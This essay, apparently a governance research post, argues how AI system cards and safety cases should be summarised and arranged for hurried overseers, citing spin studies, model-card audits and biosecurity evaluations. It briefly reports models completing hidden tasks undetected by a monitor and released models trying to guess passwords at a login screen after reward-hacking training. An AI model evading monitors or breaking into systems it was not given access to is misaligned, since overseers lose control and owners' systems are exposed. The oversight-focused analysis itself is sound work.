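Medical researchers use the word *spin* for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Isabelle Boutron and others measured its effect in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They collected published abstracts of cancer trials that presented the treatment favourably in their conclusions even though the main result was not statistically significant, and rewrote each abstract to remove the spin. Of 300 clinicians, half read an original and half read a rewritten version. Those who read the originals rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

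The difference is modest, and the plausible range runs from almost nothing (0.07) to 1.35. But these readers should have been hard to mislead, since they had published clinical trials, worked on them or reviewed grant applications. They also seem to have noticed that something was wrong, because they rated the trials with slanted abstracts as less rigorous (by 0.59 points) and were more interested in reading the full article (by 0.77). Even so, they thought better of the treatment when the abstract was slanted. An overseer might be just as suspicious of a system card's summary but not have time to read the other 300 pages.

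Patients and their carers may be easier to sway than clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (2019), Boutron tested news stories about drug research with and without spin. For stories about the later stages of drug testing, participants rated the treatment's benefit at 7.2 on average with spin and 4.9 without. That gap is about three times the gap among clinicians. Boutron did not compare the two groups directly, and news stories differ from abstracts in many ways, so lack of expertise might not be the only reason for the larger gap.

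Slanted abstracts are common. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 53 of 93 abstracts of heart trials whose main result was not statistically significant. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* found it in 107 of 128 abstracts of studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random. About a quarter of those 128 left out harmful side effects or gave them little attention. Most of the abstracts were written by researchers who had to satisfy journal editors and referees, whereas an AI developer summarising its own system card has a product to sell and usually no editor.

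A short summary can mislead a hurried reader even if every sentence in it is true. For example, someone could write an accurate page about GPT-6 Astra's alignment and leave out that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. A legislator who read only that page would not know to ask about it.

However, an incomplete summary can be useful if its author has no stake in the outcome. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which participants could hand tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. A system's quality depended on its accuracy and the quality of its data. In some versions participants saw only the accuracy, but they still chose much better than people who saw neither measure. The advantage shrank when most of the systems were bad.

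Participants in that experiment who could see both measures avoided the poor systems, but they still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They would have done better by delegating all of them. This supports giving readers a few well-chosen facts, at least for a choice this simple.

The researchers chose which facts the labels showed, and the labels were honest. In a real market, as Erlei and colleagues note, companies have reason to publish good news, hide bad news and obscure the rest with complexity. An accuracy score that a regulator requires from every company is therefore more useful than one a company chooses to publish because it looks good.

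None of the spin trials used an AI document, and they measured opinions more than decisions. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* examined 35 reports, but only two dealt with the effect on readers, and only one of those looked at an actual decision. A slanted summary would probably raise an overseer's opinion of a model, but nobody yet knows how often it would change a vote or a ruling.

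### How little researchers have tested on overseers

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-society group, looked for evidence that documentation leads to better decisions about AI. They gathered 37 proposed formats for documenting AI and 22 studies with data on how such documents work in practice. For 26 of the 37 formats, the only evaluation they list is a feasibility check, in which someone filled in the template for a real or imaginary system. This doesn't show whether anyone can use the completed document.

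Most of the 22 studies observed people who build or work with AI, in an experiment or at their jobs. The others examined published documents. Winecoff and Bogen have no category for studies of regulators, board members or legislators, though they did not search exhaustively and Bogucka's experiment came later. They warn that documents written for use inside a company may not suit outsiders, who have different expertise and goals.

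In one experiment, people without technical training used a model's documentation to judge its risks. A significant proportion could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose, and others struggled even with simplified measures of accuracy. One participant said, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if finding something took a lot of effort.

Winecoff and Bogen also describe a study in which people who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often raised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Neither group could turn its concerns into a concrete plan. A short list of questions might therefore give an overseer some of the benefit of a summary, and someone other than the developer could provide it.

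Anna Kawakami and others interviewed legal and civil-society readers of AI documentation, who are closer to the overseers considered here. Bogucka and colleagues report three problems from that study: the technical details did not match the decisions these readers had to make, the documents did not make clear what the risks would mean in the real world, and readers had few opportunities to evaluate the documents themselves. Interviews can identify such problems, but they cannot show whether a different document would have helped readers decide correctly.

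*What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports an experiment on user behaviour. Researchers added detailed model cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had previously had almost no documentation, then examined whether people used the models more. The experiment tested whether a card attracts users, but not whether those users understood the model's limits. A slanted card might attract more users.

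The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could take a real system card that describes a serious problem deep in the text and give each overseer an hour with it. One group would also get the developer's summary, another would get an independent one, and a third would get neither. The researchers would count how many people in each group found the problem and how many changed their recommendation because of it. Participants in Bogucka's study had no such problem to find, and the clinicians in Boutron's study judged the treatments from the abstracts alone.

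### What a trustworthy summary needs

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide is what went wrong for readers in the existing ones. Boutron's clinicians read conclusions that favorably presented a trial whose main result had failed. A developer's summary should therefore state near the top the finding that gives an overseer most reason to delay or restrict the release, such as that the developer could not rule out the model passing a test of dangerous abilities. If any risks remain unresolved, the summary should also give their number, which BAE did not disclose when it handed over the Nimrod safety case.

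The wording of that finding also matters. Rosenbaum's first readers went wrong because they saw a change without the level it applied to. An AI overseer who reads "four points better than the previous model" has the same problem, whereas "the model completed 12 of 40 attack exercises, compared with 10 for the previous model" gives both the level and the change. Because Rosenbaum's second table barely helped readers judge how confident the authors were, the summary should state the main doubt in the same sentence as the result or right after it.

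Developers choose which finding to present as the worst, and a developer who wants to mislead can choose a harmless one. Repeating the main document's exact wording in the summary makes it a little harder to mislead readers. Suppose the body of a system card reads "we found no serious uplift in the tests we ran, which did not include expert users". A summary that reads "the model provides no serious uplift" turns that limited result into a general claim.

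If the summary repeats the sentence from the body word for word, an overseer can search for it and see the qualifications around it. An overseer who uses an AI system to read the document can check that system's summary in the same way. Matching words do not help if the body is also slanted, as it often is. Among the heart trials, 67% of the main texts contained spin, compared with 57% of the abstracts.

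Each claim in the summary therefore needs a pointer to its evidence. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues say model cards for medical AI should also link to layers of more detailed information, and should go through user testing. The QR code on Bogucka's card led to the whole report, which is enough when a report is a few pages long. In a 300-page system card, the pointer has to give the page or table where the developer reports the test, the number of runs and the criterion for failure. A legislator's aide with an hour could then pick the claim that matters most to the next hearing and read the two pages of evidence for it.

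## How should a model card or system card be arranged?

OpenAI did not list the safety requirements its GPT-5 card was meant to address, so Khuu and colleagues had to infer them from the card's claims. Much of the difficulty came from how OpenAI worded and arranged the card.

The card did not define the important terms "safeguard", "connector" and "violent attack", so the annotators looked elsewhere for their meanings. OpenAI did define "deception", but the annotators still had to decide whether a biased answer counts as deceptive. They decided it does not, so they did not treat the tests for bias as evidence about deception. They also could not tell whether one safeguard applied before or after release. An auditor also needs OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to see what the company had promised on biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement.

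Biology had plenty of evidence, but that makes it hard to see which results mattered most. Of the 29 claims about biological and chemical capability, 23 supported no other requirement. An overseer with an hour needs to know which two or three of them settled the question. (These counts depend on the judgement of three readers, and another three might divide the card differently.)

Finding the same information in two different cards is harder still. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Nearly all these cards came from a site where anyone can post a model, so the count is weak evidence of how far OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards differ. But the paper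 also found large differences in what leading developers emphasize. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 concentrated on topics such as the model's environmental footprint, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses.

### Putting the verdicts first

A card for overseers should open with the developer's decision and, as the trials of slanted abstracts suggest, the findings that came closest to changing it. Anthropic's recent cards come fairly close to this. On 1 September 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks less, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair has more than 200 pages and opens with a four-page summary. The summary starts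 with the model's skill at coding and problem-solving. The risk verdicts begin in the fourth paragraph and have no page numbers beside them.

Two of the verdicts concern *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Anthropic's CB-1 is the ability to help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 is the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Another verdict concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

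A *claim table* would give each verdict its own row, with the evidence against it in the same place as the evidence for it. Anthropic's verdicts on biology and alignment could look like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Change since the last model | Strongest contrary evidence | Confidence | Who checked | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model could significantly help people with basic training to make and use a known weapon (CB-1) | Treated as true; safeguards applied | Same as Mythos 5 | Fully succeeded for only 1 of 10 pathogens in a test of evading DNA-order screening | Not certain; Anthropic assumes the worse case | Anthropic; three outside firms helped develop the virology tasks | 15, 21–24 |
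| The model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon (CB-2) | Threshold not crossed | Modest gains over Mythos 5 and Opus 5; same verdict | In one exercise, a team of generalists using the model outscored a team of specialists on every measure | "Some uncertainty" | Anthropic and expert panels; Dyno Therapeutics graded one test | 16, 19–21, 24–33 |
| Misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Risk is low | Up from "very low" for Mythos 5 in June | In one setting, completed hidden tasks undetected 22% of the time; an earlier model's best was 15% | Evidence slightly weaker than for Mythos 5, which staff had used for longer | Anthropic; Mythos 5 reviewed the chapter; an outside tester reported one incident | 42–44, 90–97 |

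Even three rows include details that the summary leaves out. In the summary, Anthropic writes that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". On page 15, it writes that this is difficult to say with full confidence, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. Anthropic applies the same safeguards either way, so the summary errs in the safer direction, but a journalist who read only the summary would report a precautionary judgment as a finding.

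The summary gives the alignment verdict on page 2 and says on page 4 that the model is unusually good at completing hidden tasks. The 22% figure is on page 43, and it needs more context than a table cell can hold. The test used a stronger monitoring system than the one used for the earlier model, and when Anthropic let the new model reason before acting, the rate fell to 13.9%. Anthropic concluded that the model was not significantly better at undermining oversight.

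The 22% figure is a reasonable choice of contrary evidence on alignment. A board member might care more about Anthropic's acknowledgment on page 90 that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents, because it bears on whether the company would notice the next problem. For CB-1, the contrary evidence is a test that Anthropic plans to drop because it doubts that the results reflect real-world success.

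The column for who checked the claim should give the scope of the check as well as the checker's name. For example, Anthropic reports in the summary that tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were consistent with its own assessment of automated AI research. METR had ten business days of access, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and stated in a footnote that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold. A hurried reader could easily take the summary to mean that METR had approved the verdict. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a form for recording such details.

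If nobody outside the company checked a claim, the developer should keep the row and state that there was no outside check. EvalEval, a project that tracks how developers report test results, follows a useful rule in its guide for policymakers, where a blank means "not reported" and never an estimate.

### Where the rest should go

Each risk should be covered mainly in one place in the card. Anthropic divides its discussion of alignment among a short section on pages 42 to 44, a chapter that starts on page 90 and a separate risk report from August 2026, which contains the full argument. This avoids repeating the argument in every card but makes inconsistencies more likely. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) originally described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary on 25 June and recorded the change in a dated changelog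 at the front. Every card should have a changelog like this, because an overseer may be working from an old copy.

A strict rule of one place per risk is hard to follow because the same evidence often bears on several risks. In GPT-5's card, seven claims each supported the same eight requirements. Under the rule, OpenAI would have had to print those claims in all eight sections, or print them in one and refer readers to it from the other seven. Cross-references are better for shared evidence, provided that the verdict on each risk appears in full in only one place and the summary copies its wording.

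A fixed order of sections helps anyone who reads more than one card. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as one model with two sets of safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to the table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), biology is still in section 2.2, METR's findings in 2.3.6 and the update on alignment risk in 2.4. Someone who had read the September card could go straight to them. The findings from pilot use inside the company had moved from 6.2 to 6.3, which is a minor nuisance for a person but could break a link or a script.

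Companies don't share a standard order. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 fields that every important model's documentation should include, and would let developers otherwise keep their own card formats. This seems more realistic than a complete template, which would have no heading for a danger that nobody foresaw when writing it. Developers might also fill headings that didn't apply to them with boilerplate.

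Readers who follow the field closely look first for what is new. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* covers mainly "areas of change" because its reviewer had already read so many system cards. A *delta*, a statement of what has changed since the previous version or model, would help other readers focus on changes too. A good delta can be very short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model poses very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The quoted clause tells an overseer that the risk has risen, which the rating alone would not show.

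A developer can make a new model look better by choosing which older model to compare it with. On Anthropic's automated test of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic reported both comparisons, but a less candid company could have reported only the one with Mythos 5 and called the new model an improvement. Developers should therefore compare a new model with both its direct predecessor and the best model they have already released.

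The test also has to stay the same. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) and lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic considers these differences meaningless, and it is probably right, but they would still reverse a delta compiled from two different cards.

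Readers can also miss a large change when it is reported as a long series of small ones, much as Boeing's revisions of older documents hid the growth of MCAS. Mowshowitz raises this worry about the biology results for version 5.2, which he calls a modest improvement all round: "The frog continues to boil." One remedy is to add a comparison with a fixed reference point, such as the last model for which the developer wrote out its whole argument. Anthropic's risk reports could provide that reference point, since each card already lists its amendments to the latest report.

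Definitions belong next to the first use of a term, including in the summary. Anthropic explains CB-1 there in half a sentence, but also reports on the "helpful-only variant" of the model and does not explain until page 12 that this is a version without safeguards. Repeating definitions makes a card longer, and shortening them can change their meaning. In the summary, CB-1 is about helping someone "synthesize a known weapon". The full definition on page 15 also includes using the weapon, and covers only weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A developer can keep the meaning consistent by writing one short definition and using it everywhere.

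### Reporting a single test

An overseer who follows a page reference from the claim table usually arrives at a test score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out what a developer needs to report with that score. Its 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, cover question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Each criterion has a minimum standard, a fuller standard and a sample passage about an imaginary model.

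Five items matter most to a reader in a hurry. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 covers all five for one test, in which a model must analyse and design RNA sequences.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it | Anthropic's RNA test |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | A score means little unless the reader knows which danger it relates to | Predicting how well RNA sequences perform an unnamed function, then designing better ones, a skill useful for many kinds of new weapon |
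| The result that would count as a warning | Readers cannot otherwise tell a high score from a worrying one | An average better than three-quarters of the human participants, and then better than the best of them |
| How people did | A human score is easier to interpret than another model's | 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning and biology, with two to three hours each |
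| How hard the testers tried to draw out the ability | A low score may only mean that they asked badly | Eight attempts, each with up to two hours of computing tools |
| Which version they tested | An early or restricted version may do worse than the one on sale | The final version of Mythos 5.1 |

Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both parts of the test, and on the prediction part one of its eight attempts beat the best human score. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as an early indicator. The five items help readers see why, because they show that the model matched very good specialists on an afternoon's task, which is worrying but far from developing a weapon.

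The same card is less helpful about the virology test. Anthropic set the warning mark at the average expert's score of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had also scored more than twice the mark, so readers learn nothing new about this model from its passing. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards for a detailed description of the test. McCaslin and colleagues would not give credit for that description, because they want third parties to have all the evidence in one place and so count only what is in the document itself.

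They also ask developers to state whether they set the warning threshold before running the test. In their sample passage, a hypothetical developer records in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacked expert skill at fixing laboratory problems. A higher score would call for more testing. The passage is only a few lines long, and an overseer could use it without knowing any virology.

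Small details of method can change what a score appears to show. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an example from OpenAI's card for o3. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one right answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which format it had used but didn't say that this format might hide an improvement.

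The human baseline matters just as much. In its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. An official who saw only Google's chart would have learned that the model was better than the last one, but not that it could match people with years of training.

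Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one card, but no single card met nearly that many. On any one test, the Gemini card met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and the other two met about half at best. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

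The auditors helped write the standard, so we would expect them to find its criteria important. They did send their assessments to the companies and consider any objections. The cards are also old now, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Still, EvalEval finds that only about 3% of the scores in its much broader collection come with complete documentation of the test setup.

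McCaslin and colleagues judge only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion and still have run a poor test. If a detail could help an attacker, they suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the card.

### What score would have changed the verdict?

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that version 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he complained that he could not tell how far it was from that threshold. He asked for clarity on "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

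The passages he quotes from the card show why. In one exercise, teams used the model to write plans, which graders scored. No plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. An overseer has no way to know whether Anthropic would have worried at 20 days or at 200, or whether a plan that scored 5 would have changed its mind.

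In the card for version 5.1, Anthropic argues that automated tests measure narrow skills under favourable conditions, leave out much of what happens in a real laboratory, and can miss a general improvement that makes biological research more productive. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on what experts report after working with the model. The experts said version 5.1 rarely had new ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged it, and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses ruled out CB-2, whatever the test scores.

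This is a sensible way to judge whether a model can replace a leading scientist, and a single cut-off score would probably be worse. The expert ratings for version 5.1 varied too much to support one. Two chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero on the same scale. Fixed scores also go out of date. Anthropic's recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of its older tests of AI research, and the company now gives those tests little weight.

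But companies could meet Mowshowitz's request, and a similar one Reed and colleagues made a year earlier, without setting a single binding score. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish an *indicative* set of results in advance, which they could later depart from if they explained why. Anthropic already has the material for such a set. Its experts rate models from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to that of a world-leading specialist, and none has yet given a 4. The company could write, for example, that it would expect to treat a model as CB-2 if several experts gave it a 4 and teams of generalists matched specialists in two separate exercises.

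Anthropic does something like this for AI research. In one of its tests, a model has to find the causes of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff have solved. Anthropic expects a model that could replace those staff to score at least 85%. It also looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its research that it can attribute to AI, and said in September that it had not seen one. In November, Mowshowitz objected to the same conclusion for version 5.2. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three.

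Mowshowitz may be wrong about this, since 1.9 is less than two and METR's estimate is uncertain. But Anthropic had published a number, so he could compare it with outside evidence and say exactly where he disagreed. He could only report that the biology decision seemed right to him, a judgment that a legislator or board member without his experience could not make.

### The case for long cards

Expert readers would lose a good deal of information if developers cut system cards to 20 pages so that overseers would read them. Reed and colleagues could audit only three developers, partly because some others had published too little about their biology tests to compare with the standard. They found the problem with o3's virology score because OpenAI had mentioned the answer format.

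Corrections also take up space. On page 85 of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic explains that an outside testing company mislabelled some results in earlier cards. In those tests, the models were supposed to answer without reasoning first, but they had been reasoning. Few legislators need this correction, but it matters to anyone comparing security scores across several cards.

Even experts don't read all of a long card. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card for those models, gave up on parts of it because it was so long. Length also makes it easy to miss important findings. For example, Anthropic reports on pages 100 to 102 of the card for version 5.1 that some of the exercises it used to train the model to operate a computer had rewarded it for guessing passwords. When Anthropic later showed its released models a login screen without giving them the password, all of them tried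 to get in every time. The company reviewed all the exercises, found that about half either encouraged cheating or left room for it, and temporarily removed those from future training.

An expert can use those three pages to judge whether the repair is likely to work. Anthropic mentions the problem in its list of alignment findings on page 92, but not in the four-page summary, the only part many overseers will read. It could have added a sentence about the problem to the summary without cutting anything from the chapter.

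## How should a safety case present its argument?

A safety case breaks a top claim, such as "this model is safe enough to release", into smaller claims until a test result or other evidence can support each one directly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a case: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A developer already relies on this kind of argument when it releases a model because the model did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Writing out the steps lets an overseer say which one is wrong.

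### Two ways to draw an argument

Engineers used to write safety arguments as ordinary prose. They turned to diagrams because prose made it hard to be sure that everyone involved understood an argument the same way, according to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019).

The more widely used notation is *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes its main shapes. A rectangle contains a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram contains a strategy, the reason for dividing that goal into smaller ones. An oval contains evidence, and a rounded rectangle contains context, such as which users the claim covers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that authors can also mark a goal as "undeveloped", meaning they have not finished supporting it. An overseer with little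 time could learn a lot by looking for those marks first.

*Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE) has fewer parts than Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In CAE, each claim comes with evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. GSN lets authors divide an argument more finely and reuse its structure in other safety cases, but CAE is probably easier for a newcomer to read.

The choice of notation matters less than whether the author writes out the argument at all. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation to show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The paper came from the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its template starts with *risk models*, which are accounts of how someone could use the model to do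 harm. It derives test tasks from these to stand in for the harmful ones, then specifies how to run the tests and adds the results.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found a gap in a published claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) case about hacking. The case attached evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. A specialist might guess why a poor test score rules out every new kind of attack, but a board member could not, and might not notice that a step was missing.

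### A worked argument about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that its model "cannot materially help a novice build a biological weapon." The developer first has to define "novice" and "materially". McCaslin and colleagues offer sample wording that describes novices as a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who are trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly. The definition of "materially" needs a number. For example, the developer could count help as material if it raises the share of novices who complete the key laboratory steps by ten percentage points.

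The claim could then rest on five premises, arranged roughly as Goemans and colleagues suggest. The last column gives a *defeater* for each premise, a specific reason the premise might be false or its evidence insufficient.

| Premise | Evidence the developer might offer | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the realistic ways a novice would use the model | A review by outside specialists in biological weapons | The group might recruit someone with basic training, who could get more out of the model |
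| The trial tasks represent the steps at which novices usually fail | The judgement of experienced laboratory scientists | The tasks cover only parts of the process |
| Novices with the model did not do materially better than novices with only the internet | A randomised trial in a laboratory | The trial was too small to rule out a material gain |
| Participants got as much help from the model as a real user could | A version that does not refuse, with training for participants | A real user might connect the model to tools that the trial left out |
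| The released model is no more capable than the one in the trial | Version records, and a rule that upgrades reopen the case | The developer might add a new ability without recognising it as an upgrade |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a trial like the one in the third row, a randomised study of 153 people doing laboratory tasks modelled on parts of a virology procedure. Access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, although they made modest gains at intermediate stages. A developer could easily misreport this as "the models gave no help", when a result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small to distinguish a real benefit from chance.

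By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices could use language models to do computer-based biology tasks that once took years of training, and that the models' safeguards did not meaningfully hinder them. It is not yet known whether this carries over to a physical laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at finding faults in virology procedures. The developer's argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a model's instructions cannot make up for a novice's lack of hands-on skill.

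Evidence about models from mid-2025 is also weak support for a claim about a model released at the end of 2026. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to give people with basic training significant help with known weapons, so it could not honestly use this argument for them. For such models, *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests arguing that safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Either argument would need a new top claim and different evidence. Khuu and colleagues found that half the evidence in the GPT-5 card for "little to no" chemical or biological capability was about safeguards. Such evidence cannot show that the model lacks the capability, because a filter may stop a novice from getting an answer that the model could otherwise give.

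The author should record what happened to each defeater. One defeater, for example, concerns tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that software which lets a model plan and use other programs can make it more capable, and can produce help that the model alone would refuse to give. If the developer repeated the trial with such software and novices still gained nothing material, the author could record the defeater as answered and cite the result. If the developer didn't run that trial, the author would have to limit the top claim to use without tools or list the defeater as unresolved.

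Stating what kind of evidence supports each premise also helps. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes test results, comparisons with other systems and structured expert judgement, among other kinds. In the worked argument, the list of ways to misuse the model and the choice of tasks both rest on expert judgement. An overseer who sees only a large randomised trial might think the whole case is experimental.

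Feakins and colleagues would still find this case too narrow, because it covers only the moment of release. In their view, aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They would want to know things such as whether the developer changed the model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons, and what the developer will monitor after release. One row on each would probably be enough for a hurried reader.

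### Finding the premise that needs most attention

A safety case can look stronger than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer is 95% confident in each of four premises but only 70% confident in the fifth, the result of the trial. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the chance that all five are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 57%.

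| What the developer does | Chance that all five premises are true | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0% | – |
| Runs a bigger trial, raising confidence in the result from 70% to 95% | 77.4% | 20.4 points |
| Improves its version records, raising confidence in that premise from 95% to 99% | 59.4% | 2.4 points |

Most of this difference comes from how much doubt each premise has left to remove. Each point added to the weak premise raises the total by about 0.8 points, and each point added to a strong one raises it by 0.6. But a strong premise has only five points of doubt left, so even complete certainty about the version records would raise the total by three points.

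Premises in a safety case are rarely independent. The same team may have listed the routes to a weapon, chosen the tasks and run the trial, so a mistaken idea of how novices work could undermine all three premises. The developer can still calculate the minimum chance that all five premises are true by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100%. Four doubts of 5% and one of 30% add up to 50%, so the chance is at least 50%. It is at most 70%, the chance that the weakest premise is true. The bigger trial would raise this range to 75–95%, whereas better version records would raise it only to 54–70%. Strengthening the weakest premise therefore helps more, whether or not the premises are independent.

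High confidence in a whole case is hard to reach. To be 95% confident in a case with five independent premises, a reader would have to be about 99% certain of each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about hacking and considers such confidence very hard to achieve, especially for claims about an uncertain future. It suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If the developer found a second, unrelated argument for the trial premise that was also 70% convincing, the chance of both failing would be 9%. Confidence in the premise would rise to 91%, and in the whole case to 74%. Two trials of the same outdated model would not give this increase, because both could be wrong for the same reason.

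The first page of a safety case should therefore name the weakest premises its conclusion depends on. It can leave out a doubtful premise if the conclusion would stand without it. For the worked argument, the developer might write: "Our conclusion depends most on a laboratory trial with 150 novices. The trial found no significant benefit from the model, but it could have missed a gain of ten percentage points, which we would consider material." A legislator who read only those two sentences would know what to ask about.

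There are good objections to putting numbers on premises. Nobody has hundreds of earlier risk lists from which to calculate how often such a list is complete, so "95%" is only someone's judgement. A developer that wants to release a model can write 98% instead. An author can also change the total by rearranging the argument. Splitting one 95% premise into three parts and giving each part 95% lowers the combined figure to 86%, even though the model hasn't changed.

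More sophisticated methods have not solved the problem. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from every one by altering the proposers' own examples (described in Rushby, 2017). Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks the methods failed because they treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) would calculate probabilities only for a case whose logic is already sound, and mainly for less critical systems or to judge what doubt remains.

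Readers could also wrongly take a total of 57% to mean that the model has a 43% chance of helping someone build a weapon. The model could be harmless even if one premise is false. For these reasons, a developer probably should not print the total on the first page. But the order of the premises is less sensitive to bad guesses. If the right figure for the trial were 80%, raising it to 95% would still add about 12 points to the total, compared with less than three for improving a strong premise. The developer can publish that order with a sentence explaining each doubt, and an overseer can dispute the order without accepting any of the percentages.

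### The short document at the top

British nuclear operators put a short document at the top of the safety case, above the detailed material. ONR's *Safety cases*, issued in June 2026, calls this the overall safety report. It sets out the claims and the main arguments for them, and summarises the hazards, the measures against them, the remaining risk and whether the operator is complying with the law. It should make sense on its own and direct readers to the rest of the case. Reports on individual facilities or activities come below it, with analyses, test data and records at the bottom.

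ONR's new guide replaces its 2022 guide and a separate guide to periodic reviews. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that ONR was responding to a government review that called for simpler safety cases with less duplication. ONR shortened its guidance but kept its standards for safety cases essentially the same. In ONR's view, signs of a poor case include "excessive detail in the head document" and highly technical language that users can't understand, perhaps because nobody tested the case for usability.

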